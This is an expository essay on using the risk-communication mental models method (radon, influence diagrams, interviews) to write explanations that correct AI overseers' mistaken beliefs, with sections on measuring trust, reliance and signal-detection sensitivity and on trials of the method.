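# Designing explanations that correct overseers' mistaken mental models of AI systems

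## Mental models and the five-step method of risk communication

People who supervise AI systems act partly on their beliefs about those systems, and some of those beliefs are wrong. Hospitals, for instance, use AI tools to search head scans for bleeding. Suppose a radiologist notices that one of these tools misses small bleeds near the base of the skull, and she corrects the report each time. After a few weeks she stops looking closely at that region because she believes the tool has learned from her corrections. But the vendor trained the model once and will not change it before the next release, so the tool still misses these bleeds, and now she misses them too.

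An explanation of the tool might have prevented this, but only if it included the one fact she lacked, that corrections do not change the tool. A page about the neural network's design would not have changed her belief. Risk communication, the study of how to inform people about hazards, has a method for such cases. Its practitioners map what specialists know and what the audience believes, then explain only the differences that affect the audience's decisions.

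The radiologist is an *overseer*, a person who must accept, reject, correct or stop what an AI system does. Her *mental model* of the tool is her internal picture of how it works, which she uses to predict its behavior and decide what to do. It consists largely of causal beliefs, and because it simplifies the world it can be inaccurate or incomplete, as *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* notes. The *expert model* combines what specialists know that is relevant to the audience's decision. A *gap* is a difference between the expert model and the audience's mental model, either a missing belief or a false one. A colleague who has never wondered whether the tool changes after delivery has a missing belief, and is probably easier to help than the radiologist, who has a false belief to unlearn.

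*Reliance* means acting on the system's output. The radiologist might tell an interviewer that she is wary of AI and still sign off a scan based on the tool's output, which is why researchers measure trust and reliance separately. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. The radiologist trusts the tool too much for the base of the skull, but her trust may be about right elsewhere. Another doctor, who once saw the tool fail badly and now overrides every flag it raises, trusts it too little. A message that made everyone more trusting, or everyone more suspicious, would help one of these doctors and harm the other.

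Researchers who study how people use computers also distinguish *functional* mental models (knowing how to use a system) from *structural* ones (knowing how it works inside). The radiologist's functional model is fine, since she can open the score, overrule it and file a corrected report, but her structural model is mistaken. The distinction also applies outside computing, for example to radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and on which the founders of the method did much of their early work. A homeowner with a functional model can set out a test kit and post it to a laboratory. A structural model covers where the gas comes from, how it gets in and how long it stays. Functional knowledge is enough to follow the kit's instructions, but it doesn't help the homeowner decide whether to buy one. More structural detail doesn't necessarily help either, because one structural fact about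 radon changes what people do and a great many others have no effect.

### Radon and the choice of what to explain

Radon seeps from the soil into buildings, and breathing it for years raises the risk of lung cancer. In 1987, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution, including radon, much lower (Bostrom, 1997, *Risk Perceptions*). The agency sent out hundreds of thousands of copies of a citizen's guide and told householders to test their homes for radon.

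The guide missed a common misconception about radon. *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values* (Granger Morgan, 1997) reports that about a third of Americans believed radon contaminates a house permanently and that nothing can be done about it, but gives no details of the survey behind the figure. Granger Morgan did not think the belief foolish, because people had heard of long-lived radioactive waste and of pesticides that linger for decades, and nobody had told them that radon's decay products have very short half-lives. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, 2023) reports that people in interviews talked about radon as though it were like the toxic material at a site under Superfund, the US hazardous waste cleanup programme. A homeowner can in fact fix the problem readily, usually by installing a pipe and a fan that draw the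 gas from under the floor, and the hazard fades soon after the supply stops.

To homeowners who do not know this, measuring seems like bad advice. They would expect a high reading to leave them with a problem they could not fix and a moral dilemma about whether to disclose it when they sold the house. Granger Morgan concludes that such people may quite rationally have decided not to measure.

The guide was written the way organisations usually write such things. They ask a radiation physicist what people should be told about radon, have a public relations firm turn the answer into a brochure, and, if they are careful, might then pay for a study of its effect. According to Granger Morgan, nobody in this process finds out what readers already think, though they will interpret every sentence in the light of it, or works out the minimum they need to know to make the choice at hand. He adds that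 many risk messages lack even that minimum.

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, in *Our Mental Models Approach*, propose a rule to use instead of asking the physicist: a message should contain what people need to know and do not already know. They call the rule seemingly simple and say that communicators break it remarkably often. Under this rule, a radon brochure should leave out the chain of isotopes through which radon decays, which matters to a physicist but doesn't affect any homeowner's decision. The danger of radiation does affect the decision, but most readers already know about it, so it needs a few words at most. The brochure should open with the fact that radon does not last, because this affects the decision and a third of the audience believed the opposite.

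A *targeted explanation* is one whose content was chosen in this way, to close gaps the writer had first identified. A *generic explanation* is one whose writer did not find out what the audience believes. It may still be accurate, clear and well illustrated. The EPA's first guide was generic. After Granger Morgan's group briefed the agency's staff at length, the EPA published a second version that Morgan calls much improved.

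Readers have little time and do not pick well from long lists, so telling them everything, though simpler, works poorly. *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, 2017) gives the example of climate change experts, who often give the public a long list of ways to save energy. People still attend to the most visible ones, such as turning off the lights, which save rather little. A generic explanation that includes the crucial fact only after many pages has much the same weakness.

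### The five steps

The rule is only usable if somebody can find out what people need to know and what they already know. A group of psychologists, engineers and an economist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed a procedure for doing so, and Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set it out in *Risk Communication* (2002). In the outline that *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of studies that used the method, adapts from their book, there are five steps:

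1. Build an expert model, in the form of an influence diagram.
2. Interview members of the audience about their beliefs, and compare these with the expert model.
3. Survey a larger sample to see how common each belief is.
4. Draft the message.
5. Test the message on readers, and revise it.

Kara Morgan and Fischhoff also count five steps but divide them slightly differently. They split the first step in two, make comparing the two models a separate step, combine drafting with testing, and have no separate survey.

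**The expert model.** The communicator starts with a decision, here whether to test a house for radon and whether to pay for a repair. Experts know far more about radon than this decision requires, and the book's chapter *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* recommends letting the decision determine what goes into the model. The chapter also says that no single expert needs to have the whole model in mind. A geologist may know about soil gas and a builder about fans, and drawing the diagram can force both to think about how the parts of their field fit together in a way they never had to before.

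Experts may also disagree with one another, as Bostrom points out, over which harms to count and how to combine the size of a harm with its probability. She cites a survey in which life scientists judged nuclear power riskier than other scientists did. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin want the panel to include opposing views when a topic is contested. They also want confidentiality for panel members, so that members can say things their colleagues would not like.

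An *influence diagram* is a chart of factors joined by arrows, where an arrow means that knowing one factor changes the prediction of another. Decision analysts invented the form. An arrow runs from a person's age to the severity of a COVID-19 infection, for example, because someone who learns the patient's age will revise the forecast. A very small diagram for radon, with the homeowner's choices in it, might look like this:

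- radon in the soil → radon in the indoor air → risk of lung cancer
- test result → decision to repair → radon in the indoor air

Removing the last arrow, from the repair to the indoor air, leaves roughly the mental model of someone who thinks radon is permanent. Everything else in the model can be correct. This person may know that the gas comes from the soil, that it causes cancer and that a cheap kit will detect it. But they have no reason to want the test result, because in this model it leads to no action that lowers the risk.

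A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the one link. Let *p* be the chance that the house has a high level, *H* the value of the harm that a repair would prevent, *R* the cost of the repair and *T* the cost of the test. For a homeowner who would repair if the result were high, testing is worth

*p*(*H* − *R*) − *T*.

With invented figures of *p* = 0.1, *H* = $10,000, *R* = $1,500 and *T* = $50, testing is worth $800, so the homeowner should test. For a homeowner who believes that no repair works, *H* is zero and there will be no repair. The test can instead bring the burden *D* of knowing about a problem that the homeowner must then disclose to a buyer or hide. Testing is now worth −*T* − *pD*, a loss of $550 if *D* is $5,000.

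Neither expression includes the total harm from radon, because *H* is only the harm that a repair would prevent. If a campaign persuaded this homeowner that radon is twice as deadly as she had thought, *H* would still be zero and she would have no new reason to test, though she might well be frightened. Bostrom warns of this effect, where incomplete information makes a risk seem more severe without showing how to control it.

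The diagram has to be nearly finished before anyone designs the interviews, since it determines which topics they must cover. As Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues explain in *Mental Models Interviews*, the interviewer tries to get people to talk as much as possible while introducing as few of other people's ideas and terms as possible. The interviewer opens with a request such as "Tell me about radon". If the answer mentions the basement, the interviewer repeats that remark and asks to hear more about it. The interviewer waits until the person has run out of things to say before adding a little structure and going through how exposure happens and what its effects are.

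Interviewing people about their mental models is harder than it sounds. For the first radon interviews, the Carnegie Mellon group had engineering students record conversations with their friends. Within minutes, most of the friends realized that the student knew a lot about radon and began asking the questions themselves. The group then hired a public health nurse and trained her in what Granger Morgan describes as an "Eliza-like" technique, after the 1960s computer program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions.

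The interviews take a lot of work. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin estimate that each one lasts 30 to 90 minutes, and researchers must then transcribe it and code it topic by topic. But only a few interviews are needed. Granger Morgan finds that few new ideas emerge after about 20 interviews if the audience is reasonably well defined, while Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin put the number at 10 to 15.

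Interviewers heard beliefs that Granger Morgan thought investigators in an office would never have imagined. One was that radon is permanent. Another was that exposure comes mainly from industrial or mining waste, such as uranium mine tailings, when for most people it comes from the soil under the house. Someone who holds this second belief and lives far from any mine might see no need for a test.

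The comparison can also reveal flaws in the expert model. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe a food-safety project in Kenya in which farmers had rejected a chemical dip for disinfecting poultry carcasses. The experts did not know that shoppers avoided dipped meat because they feared the chemical. When this happens, the communicators add the missing factor to the expert model and, if necessary, bring in a scientist who knows about it. The radon diagram above has the same flaw, since it omits selling the house.

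It is not always obvious, though, who is mistaken, and the method has no mechanical test for this. For example, some people say they can feel the electric field when they walk under a power line. Bostrom judges this to be probably a misconception, because almost nobody meets fields strong enough to feel in daily life. Her verdict seems right, but it took judgement, because very strong fields do produce sensations and one could instead treat the disagreement as being about circumstances.

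Twenty interviews can uncover a belief without showing whether it is common. In an early interview about power lines, one person explained that radiation leaks out of nuclear plants, travels along the wires and drips off onto people. The researchers thought they had a serious problem, but later studies showed that hardly anybody else believed this, and a brochure refuting it would have wasted its readers' time. Researchers can survey many people at low cost to find out which beliefs are widespread and which are rare. The survey may even show that the audience's beliefs are close enough to the expert model that no message is necessary. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* observes that people who start on the method tend to overlook this possibility.

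Interviews come before the questionnaire partly because people pick up information from the questions and repeat it as their own opinion, and partly because designers can ask only about what has occurred to them. In the pilot of one survey, respondents had seven minutes to list all the risks they could think of, and they listed losing their jobs, problems in their love lives and eternal damnation. The designers had meant risks to health, safety and the environment, so they rewrote the instructions. A ready-made list of environmental hazards would have hidden the misunderstanding, because respondents would have rated the items on it anyway.

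The questionnaire covers the topics that the experts consider relevant and the beliefs that came up in the interviews, in the interviewees' own words where possible. Granger Morgan's group struggled to write plain-language questions about electromagnetic fields that every physicist would answer in the same way.

A survey can also show that there is more than one audience. Bostrom quotes figures from Georgia in the early 1990s showing that 39% of people had never heard of radon, including 57% of those in households with incomes under $25,000 and 33% of those in richer ones. A single leaflet may work poorly both for people who have no beliefs about radon and for people who have a false one, such as that it is permanent.

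**The message.** The earlier steps largely determine the content. The writers address misunderstandings that are common and affect what people do, and leave out the rest of the science. They also address practical obstacles to acting on the decision. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend text that an American child of ten to twelve could read, and report that readers do not judge simpler text to be lower in quality.

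Kara Morgan and Fischhoff also advise against the popular layout that sets "myths" beside "facts". They cite studies in which readers of such brochures were more likely to remember the myths than readers of brochures with only the facts. For radon, it would be safer to explain that the gas decays quickly and that a repair stops more from coming in than to print in bold the claim that radon lasts forever and then deny it. They recommend that writers connect the new facts to what readers already think and reinforce the parts that are correct.

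To test the draft, members of the audience read it aloud and say whatever comes to mind. This reveals which passages they find unclear or understand differently than the writer intended, and what they looked for but did not find. After each revision, the technical experts check that the simpler wording is still true, and the draft may go back and forth several times. A controlled test, in which some people read the new message and others read something else, is worth setting up only after these revisions.

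Even experienced risk communicators can misjudge how the public will respond to a message, so their advice is not a substitute for these steps. Granger Morgan describes a case in which the Chemical Manufacturers Association asked three leading experts on risk communication to review the literature and advise plant managers on how to compare risks when speaking to the public. The experts wrote a manual with 14 sample passages for the manager of an ethylene oxide plant, some to follow and some to avoid. Morgan's group at Carnegie Mellon asked several samples of Americans how acceptable each passage was, and found no correlation between the experts' judgments and the public's. The group also found important problems in its own drafts every time it evaluated them.

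*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* found more than 100 papers applying the method, but in 90 of them the work stopped before anyone had designed and evaluated a message.

### Overseers as an audience for the method

The method was designed for members of the public, but overseers of AI systems resemble them in relevant ways. They face a definite set of decisions, have little time to study, and start with beliefs that are often sensible extrapolations from other things they have used. For example, a phone keyboard learns from its owner's corrections, so an overseer might reasonably suppose that a hospital's software does too.

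An overseer's beliefs matter because oversight consists largely of deciding when to step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task and requires people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Gaube and colleagues argue that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise that action is called for and the control to carry it out. An explanation can supply only the understanding. If the radiologist had no authority to overrule the tool, or only ten seconds for each scan, correcting her beliefs would achieve very little. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

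Overseeing an AI system also involves several kinds of people. A radiologist may correct a single report, a developer may watch for a decline in accuracy over months, and a compliance officer may order retraining. Because their decisions differ, each would need a different influence diagram and very likely a different explanation. The radiologist's diagram would have an arrow to the tool's future errors from the vendor's next release, but not from her corrections. She mistakenly believes that her corrections affect those errors, so her mental model has an extra arrow, whereas the homeowner's was missing one.

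The comparison with radon is weaker in two respects. A homeowner decides once whether to test, so correcting one belief can settle the matter. An overseer has to decide again with every output, and she cannot tell from a true general belief about the tool whether a given output is right. The method also assumes that the expert model is more accurate than the audience's, which is hardly in doubt for radon. But the developers of a large neural network often cannot say why it produced a given output, so an expert model for overseers will have to rest mostly on what they can establish from outside, such as where the errors cluster and whether the system changes with use.

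Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act will require some of this understanding. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including noticing anomalies and unexpected performance. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to interpret the system's output correctly. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it.

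These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

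Article 14 does not require a provider to find out what overseers already believe. A vendor could fully and accurately describe the capacities and limitations of the radiologist's tool, but if the writers didn't anticipate that users might expect it to learn from corrections, she could read the whole description and still believe that it does.

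## How to measure whether an explanation worked

Suppose the vendor of the radiologist's tool adds a sentence to its description saying that corrections do not change the tool. To find out whether the sentence helped, the vendor could quiz radiologists on this fact or survey them on whether they trust the tool less. It could also check the hospital's logs to see whether they accept fewer of the tool's outputs, or compare their diagnoses with the patients' true diagnoses to see whether they catch more of the bleeds the tool misses.

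An explanation can affect the accuracy of an overseer's mental model, their stated trust in the AI system, how much they rely on it, and the quality of their oversight decisions. Studies often use one of these outcomes as a proxy for another, although an explanation can improve one and leave the others unchanged or make them worse. The vendor should care most about the quality of decisions, which is also the most expensive outcome to measure.

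### Testing the mental model

The easiest measure to run is a knowledge test, usually a list of statements that people mark true or false. If every statement is a misconception, someone who has merely become suspicious can get full marks by marking everything false. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes the same problem in memory research. A person who is shown 25 faces they have seen before and says "yes" to each one scores 100%, but may not remember any of them. A knowledge test therefore needs true statements about the system as well as false ones.

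Researchers can also ask people to predict the system's next output. This is closer to what an overseer does, but Block and Ragan, in *Micro-entries*, point out that a correct prediction does not show that the person knows why the system will behave that way. The radiologist would wrongly predict that the tool will find the next small bleed near the base of the skull. A colleague who has never wondered whether the tool learns might predict another miss because it missed the last few. He would be right without knowing that corrections have no effect.

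*How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of error in a mental model: a relevant element is missing, an irrelevant one is present, or the elements are wrongly connected. Counting a person's correct predictions does not reveal which of these errors caused the wrong ones. The paper proposes a test with a mock AI whose rules the researchers wrote. Participants watch it classify patients, then reconstruct its rules by choosing conditions from a list. The researchers count the correct elements, the missing ones and the correct connections. They can score the answers exactly because they know the mock AI's rules, whereas the rules of a large neural network are not known.

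Other methods let people use their own words. In a think-aloud study, they say their thoughts as they work, but they tend to fall silent when the task gets hard, and prompting them can interrupt their thinking. People interviewed afterwards forget details and overgeneralize. In a variant called teach-back, they explain the system to an imaginary person. They can also draw a concept map of boxes and lines. These maps are easy to compare with an influence diagram, but people need instruction and practice to draw them well.

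Block and Ragan prefer to have people write short notes throughout a session on each pattern they notice and how they explain it. The notes show when a belief changed and what prompted the change. Block and Ragan also expect the writing to make people think harder about the system, so the comparison group in a trial of an explanation would have to write notes too.

No single method is enough. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends prediction tasks followed by interviews. This seems a good default because the predictions are easy to score and the interviews can reveal the reasons behind them.

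### What people say and what they do

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a 12-item scale and a three-item short form, both validated for current AI applications. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

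But a trust score alone cannot show calibration. Suppose radiologists' average score falls from 5 to 4 out of 7 after they read the new description. The average does not show whether the radiologists who lost trust were those who had trusted the tool too much, or whether they became warier about the scans on which it fails. To find out, a researcher needs trust ratings for cases that differ in reliability, and needs to know how reliable the system is in each. It may also be unclear what a trust rating measures. In one experiment with images of skin lesions, ratings of trust overlapped with ratings of the system's accuracy.

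Stated trust is also a weak guide to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), 150 people saw forecasts of rain and 175 saw forecasts of whether borrowers would repay. Some forecasts had their probabilities adjusted to offset people's tendency to read high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. People's decisions followed these forecasts more closely than ordinary calibrated ones, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly, so a trust scale alone would have missed the change in behaviour.

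People can rely heavily on AI even when they say they don't trust it. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, yet relied on it more than on human experts, partly because it was socially easier to use.

To measure reliance itself, researchers count what people do with the outputs. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the common measures:

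- The *agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions that match the system's. It includes cases where the person would have reached the same answer alone.
- The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. It does not take account of whether the system was right.
- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right, and gives the share in which the person switched.
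- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong, and gives the share in which the person held firm.

Every measure except the agreement fraction requires people to commit to an answer before they see the system's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on the right advice, and 20 of them used this order. Overseers at work often see the output first, so they have no initial answer to compare. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, who may behave differently from experts such as radiologists.

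### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer can make two mistakes, accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one. An explanation that reduces one often increases the other, because it makes people more or less willing to accept outputs in general. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors and propose using the theory to study it.

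The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer an impression of how sound it is. Correct outputs look sounder on average, but impressions vary, and some wrong outputs look fine. The overseer accepts every output that looks sound enough to pass a threshold, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong outputs make.

Neither is directly visible, but both follow from two proportions. The hit rate *H* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer accepts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. (Some experiments on explanations report a similar figure as a false trust rate.) Then

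*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2,

where *d′* is sensitivity and *c* is the criterion. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones at all. A negative *c* means that the overseer accepts outputs readily, and a positive *c* means that the overseer tends to reject them.

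Here is an invented example in which overseers judge 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones, either without an explanation or with one of two explanations:

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Explanation A | 80 | 63 | 58.5% | 0.51 | −0.59 |
| Explanation B | 75 | 30 | 72.5% | 1.20 | −0.08 |

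With explanation A, overseers accept 20 more correct outputs but also 23 more wrong ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure, but the overseers' sensitivity has not changed, only their criterion. A might be a fluent justification attached to every output, right or wrong. With B, overseers accept more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones, so they have become better at telling them apart. B might describe the kinds of cases where the system fails.

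Accuracy alone can mislead because it mixes sensitivity with the criterion. Wixted compares two people who score 84% and 74% on the same memory test. Both have a *d′* of 2.0, and the second scores lower only because they say "yes" more readily. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) recounts that radiologists in the 1940s classified the same X-rays differently, and that researchers later traced part of the disagreement to different criteria.

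Help from an AI can change how people make decisions without measurably changing their accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups. But people who received the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and those who also received an explanation needed the least. Because a hit in this experiment is finding a theme, *d′* measures how well people do the puzzle, not how well they judge the AI.

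Other researchers define a hit as catching a wrong output. That leaves *d′* the same but reverses the sign of *c*, which can confuse anyone comparing papers.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions as the table, but counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Across ten datasets, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Putting these averages into the formula gives a *d′* of about 0.4, slightly below that of the invented overseers who had no explanation. The paper also examined 16 conditions in which the AI's answers came with explanations, and found no clear overall rise in sensitivity.

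The formulas assume that overseers' impressions of correct outputs and of wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov note that accept-or-reject data cannot test this assumption but confidence ratings can, which is a reason to ask overseers how sure they are.

Spotting an error is also different from acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI, and the researchers planted errors in some of its outputs. The experts flagged 44% of the errors and only 10% of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell them apart. But they revised only 17% of their own ratings where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong. A study of oversight should therefore record final decisions as well as flags.

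### The share of wrong outputs

The best criterion depends on how often the system is wrong and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in the terms used here sets the ideal criterion at

In the equal-variance signal detection model, the criterion for accepting an output that minimizes an overseer's expected loss is *c* = ln(*r*)/*d′*, where *d′* measures how well the overseer distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones and *r* = (share wrong / share correct) × (loss from accepting a wrong output / loss from rejecting a correct one).

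If 90% of outputs are correct, and accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, an overseer with explanation B should use a criterion of about −1.8 and accept nearly everything. If accepting a wrong output is nine times as bad, the ideal criterion is 0. On this view, over-reliance means using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. Explanation A is therefore not always harmful, and it may help people who reject too many outputs from a system that is seldom wrong.

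The ideal criterion also differs between kinds of case. The radiologist needs a stricter one for the base of the skull than elsewhere, because the tool fails more often there. If an explanation leads her to adopt it, she will reject more wrong outputs and few additional correct ones. This will appear as higher sensitivity in figures pooled over all her scans. A general fact about a system can therefore improve judgments of single outputs without identifying which of them are wrong.

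Researchers choose the share of wrong outputs in an experiment, and this choice can determine which explanation scores higher. Suppose the acceptance rates in the table stay the same but 90% of the outputs are correct. Accuracy without an explanation is still 60%, but it is 74.5% with B and 75.7% with A, so A scores higher even though it only made people more likely to accept outputs.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on used-car prices, in which 240 people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance, but they did so by making people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, explanation A would also have seemed to work, raising accuracy from 60% to about 69%.

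Acceptance rates measured in an experiment may not hold in practice. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people searching for a target missed it more often when it was rare. In one study, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. If overseers behave the same way, an experiment in which half the outputs are wrong will overstate how many errors they catch at work.

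A realistic share of errors leaves few wrong outputs for estimating *F*, though. A session of 20 outputs at 90% accuracy contains only two, so each person's *F* can only be 0, 50% or 100%, and *z* is infinite at 0 and 100%. A common correction adds half a case to each count. Wixted accepts such corrections when only a few people have extreme rates, but when many do, he prefers to fix the experiment, for instance by adding trials.

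### Who writes the test

When the people who write an explanation also write the test for it, the test tends to favour the explanation. For example, people who read a page about the tool's neural network will outscore everyone else on a quiz about its layers, but they won't read scans any better. Targeted explanations are especially open to this problem, because a test of the gaps they were written to close will probably favour them over a generic explanation that covers other things. Such a result is useful evidence that people read and remembered the explanation, but it doesn't show that the gaps mattered.

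The choice of test cases can make an explanation look more effective than it is. If every test scan contains a bleed that the tool missed near the base of the skull, an overseer who now rejects all of the tool's readings in that region will look perfect. It would be fairer to draw the scans from the hospital's own records, including many that the tool read correctly, and to have someone who won't write the explanation select them before anyone drafts it.

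Regulators will face a similar choice under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking that oversight is effective. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseers about their tendency to overtrust AI. Or the auditor can have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detect its errors and correctly override them. The checklist is much cheaper, but a vendor could pass it with an explanation that changed nobody's decisions.

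## Trials of the method on health and environmental risks

The whole method has been tested only a few times, mostly on health and environmental risks. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* (Boase et al., 2017) reviewed the papers found in a February 2014 search. Over 100 applied the method, but only 12 tested a message developed with it. These messages ranged from a one-page brochure to a booklet of more than 50 pages, on subjects as varied as radon and salmon farming.

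All 12 studies reported some benefit, mostly in knowledge. Eleven measured knowledge, and only one measured behaviour. Together they used 14 different outcome measures, so their results are hard to combine.

This record is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the studies did not compare their message with anything from outside the project. They compared versions of the message, tested the same people before and after reading it, or checked whether readers got more than half of a set of true-false questions right. Such designs can show that people learn from a message, as they do from most competent leaflets, but not that the method produces better messages. Boase and colleagues also warn that researchers may have left failures unpublished.

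Only five studies reported assigning people to messages at random:

| Subject and year | Message | Compared with | Knowledge | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radon, 1994 | Brochures | Another radon brochure; an unrelated task | Better | More favourable comments |
| Sexually transmitted disease, 2004 | Interactive video | A book with the same content; other brochures | No significant difference | Some behaviour and reported diagnoses better |
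| Animal-to-human transplants, 2009 | Text, graphics or both | Each other | Better with graphics | No difference in ease of reading |
| Mobile phone masts, 2011 | Booklet | A neutral text; a newspaper article | Better | Choices of mast site followed the evidence more closely |
| Contraceptive pill, 2012 | Brochure | Another brochure | No significant difference | No significant difference in attitudes or intentions |

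In the two trials without a knowledge gain, the comparison groups also received serious information on the same subject. Boase and colleagues consider these two the best designed of the 12, partly because the researchers followed participants for months. In the mast study, by contrast, the comparison group read a neutral text about a Swiss abbey. People will learn more about masts from a booklet on masts than from such a text, whatever method the booklet's writers used to choose its contents.

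The pill trial, which Vogt and Schaefer ran in Germany, comes closest to comparing the method with an alternative. Young women who read the brochure designed with the method learned about as much as those who read one that followed standard recommendations for evidence-based patient information. Boase and colleagues still count the trial among the 12 successes, presumably because both groups knew more afterwards than before. The other studies rarely reported how the comparison message was designed, so they cannot show whether the interviews and the influence diagram are worth the effort, or whether a quicker procedure would work nearly as well.

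### Radon brochures and power lines

The founders of the method first tested it on radon. In *Designing Risk Communications* (1994), Atman, Bostrom and colleagues used it to design two brochures, which they compared with seven others without involving readers. According to Boase and colleagues, the new brochures covered the subject no better than the others but were better structured.

The companion paper, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994), tested three radon brochures on undergraduate readers. One of the brochures came from outside the project. Another group of students did an unrelated task instead. Some of the students thought aloud as they read. The researchers also asked students to recall what they had read, solve problems about radon, answer seven multiple-choice questions on its health effects, detection and repair, and judge 58 statements.

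For each statement, the students could choose true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false or false. This scale can distinguish false beliefs from missing knowledge. A student who believes that radon is permanent can mark that claim "true", and one who has no belief about it can mark "don't know". An ordinary true-false test forces the second student to guess, and half the time the guess will be correct and be mistaken for knowledge.

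Readers of the new brochures knew more about radon and commented more favourably. But because the brochures covered the same topics, some of the gain may have come from clearer organisation, which an editor could provide without interviews. The 58 test statements also dealt with common misconceptions and experts' concepts, which the researchers had used to write the brochures. Boase and colleagues see such overlap between message and test as a general problem with the studies.

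The readers were also undergraduates, and probably few of them were deciding whether to test a house. Most of the 12 studies recruited whoever was convenient, and only four tested the message on the people it was meant for. Those people can be hard to reach. A British team that wrote safety information for small companies using hazardous chemicals got back only 7% to 12% of its postal surveys.

A better average score also does not show which part of a message helped, because a typical message addresses several misconceptions at once, though not all of them. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012) observe in *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, a chapter of the method's handbook, that the interviews and questionnaires typically uncover many more misconceptions than a message of modest length can address.

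*The Efficacy of Different Methods for Informing the Public* (Read and Morgan, 1998) avoided this problem by addressing a single misconception about high-voltage power lines. Some people worry that the magnetic fields around these lines harm their health. The paper explains that the strength of the fields usually falls with the square of the distance from the line. At 200 metres the field is one sixteenth as strong as at 50 metres, and at a kilometre it is one four-hundredth. But most people believed that any high-voltage line they could see was exposing them to strong fields. They knew that the lines produce fields but underestimated how much the fields weaken with distance.

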